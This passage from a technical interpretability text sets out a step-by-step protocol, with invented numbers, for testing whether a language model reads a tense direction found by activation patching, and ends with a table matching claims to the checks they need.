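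Liu and Chen had already shown with planted pathways that distance at the patched place is a poor guide to the mechanism. In unmodified models, they found correlations of only −0.15 to 0.21 between this distance and dependence on unusual later activity. These low correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because almost none of the successful interventions depended on such activity, so there was little variation to predict. Still, researchers need to examine the later computation directly, for example by clamping later neurons and holding attention fixed.

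### A worked protocol

Suppose a language model completes "Yesterday the committee" with "met" and "Tomorrow the committee" with "will". A researcher has trained a direction v in the residual stream after layer 12, at the last token, and thinks it encodes whether the sentence is about the past or the future. The numbers below are invented.

1. State the claim. The researcher claims that later layers read past or future from v in English sentences that begin with a time word. She sets aside sentences with other subjects, time words and templates before training, and decides which results would refute the claim.

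2. Observe ordinary runs. The average value along v is +2 for past sentences and −2 for future ones, and almost all values lie between −3 and 3. Among past sentences, those with higher values also favour "met" more strongly. If v had not varied with time at all, she would have stopped here.

3. Compare the patch with the whole state. On unseen pairs, replacing the whole input changes the logit difference by 8.0. Patching the whole state after layer 12 changes it by 5.0, and patching v changes it by 6.0. She does not count the extra 1.0 as evidence about the network. If v had been inside an MLP layer, she would also have run the nullspace/rowspace test.

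4. Repeat the search with controls. She shuffles the desired answers and trains 99 new directions, searching as many layers as she did originally. The largest effect is 0.9, so p = 0.01. The result is unlikely to come from the flexibility of the search alone.

5. Check the patched states. She measures their distance from natural states with the intended tense, and compares it with the same distance for natural states she had set aside. For 6% of pairs, the patched state is unusually far away. Without these pairs, the effect is 5.9, so they did not produce the result.

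6. Check the later computation. Clamping later neurons to their natural ranges lowers the effect of v from 6.0 to 5.7. Holding attention fixed lowers it to 4.6, compared with a fall from 5.0 to 4.2 for the whole-state patch. She identifies the attention heads responsible for the larger fall and checks whether they also respond to tense in ordinary runs.

7. Try a different intervention. She replaces the value along v with values from random sentences of either tense. The model now confuses past and future more often, which suggests that it needs v as well as being able to respond to it. If nothing had changed, she would have looked for backup components before concluding that v was unimportant.

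8. Report the result with its limits. She gives both patching effects with confidence intervals, the number of layers and random seeds she tried, the controls, and the explanations that remain possible. She concludes that the model reads tense from v in sentences of this kind. She does not claim that v is the only such direction, or that the model uses it in questions or other languages.

To claim that v is the tense variable itself, she would also need to show that changing v changes later words that depend on tense, in ways she predicted in advance and in contexts she did not use for training.

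| Claim | Checks it needs | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| v can change the answer | Unseen prompts, several contexts, and random vectors of equal length | Random vectors work as well, or the effect disappears on new prompts |
| The network uses this place | Whole-state patching with values from real runs, alone and together with other places | No effect, even after blocking compensation by later components |
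| The network reads v on these inputs | Variation in ordinary runs, edits of natural size, whole-state comparison, repeated searches with controls, and checks of later neurons and attention | The effect depends on later activity that does not occur in ordinary runs |
| v is the variable | All the checks for reading, plus predicted changes in later steps and new contexts | The edit changes one answer but not the steps that depend on it |
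| The network does not use v | Ablation with resampled values, blocked backups, and tests of other directions with the same information | An effect appears after blocking the backups |
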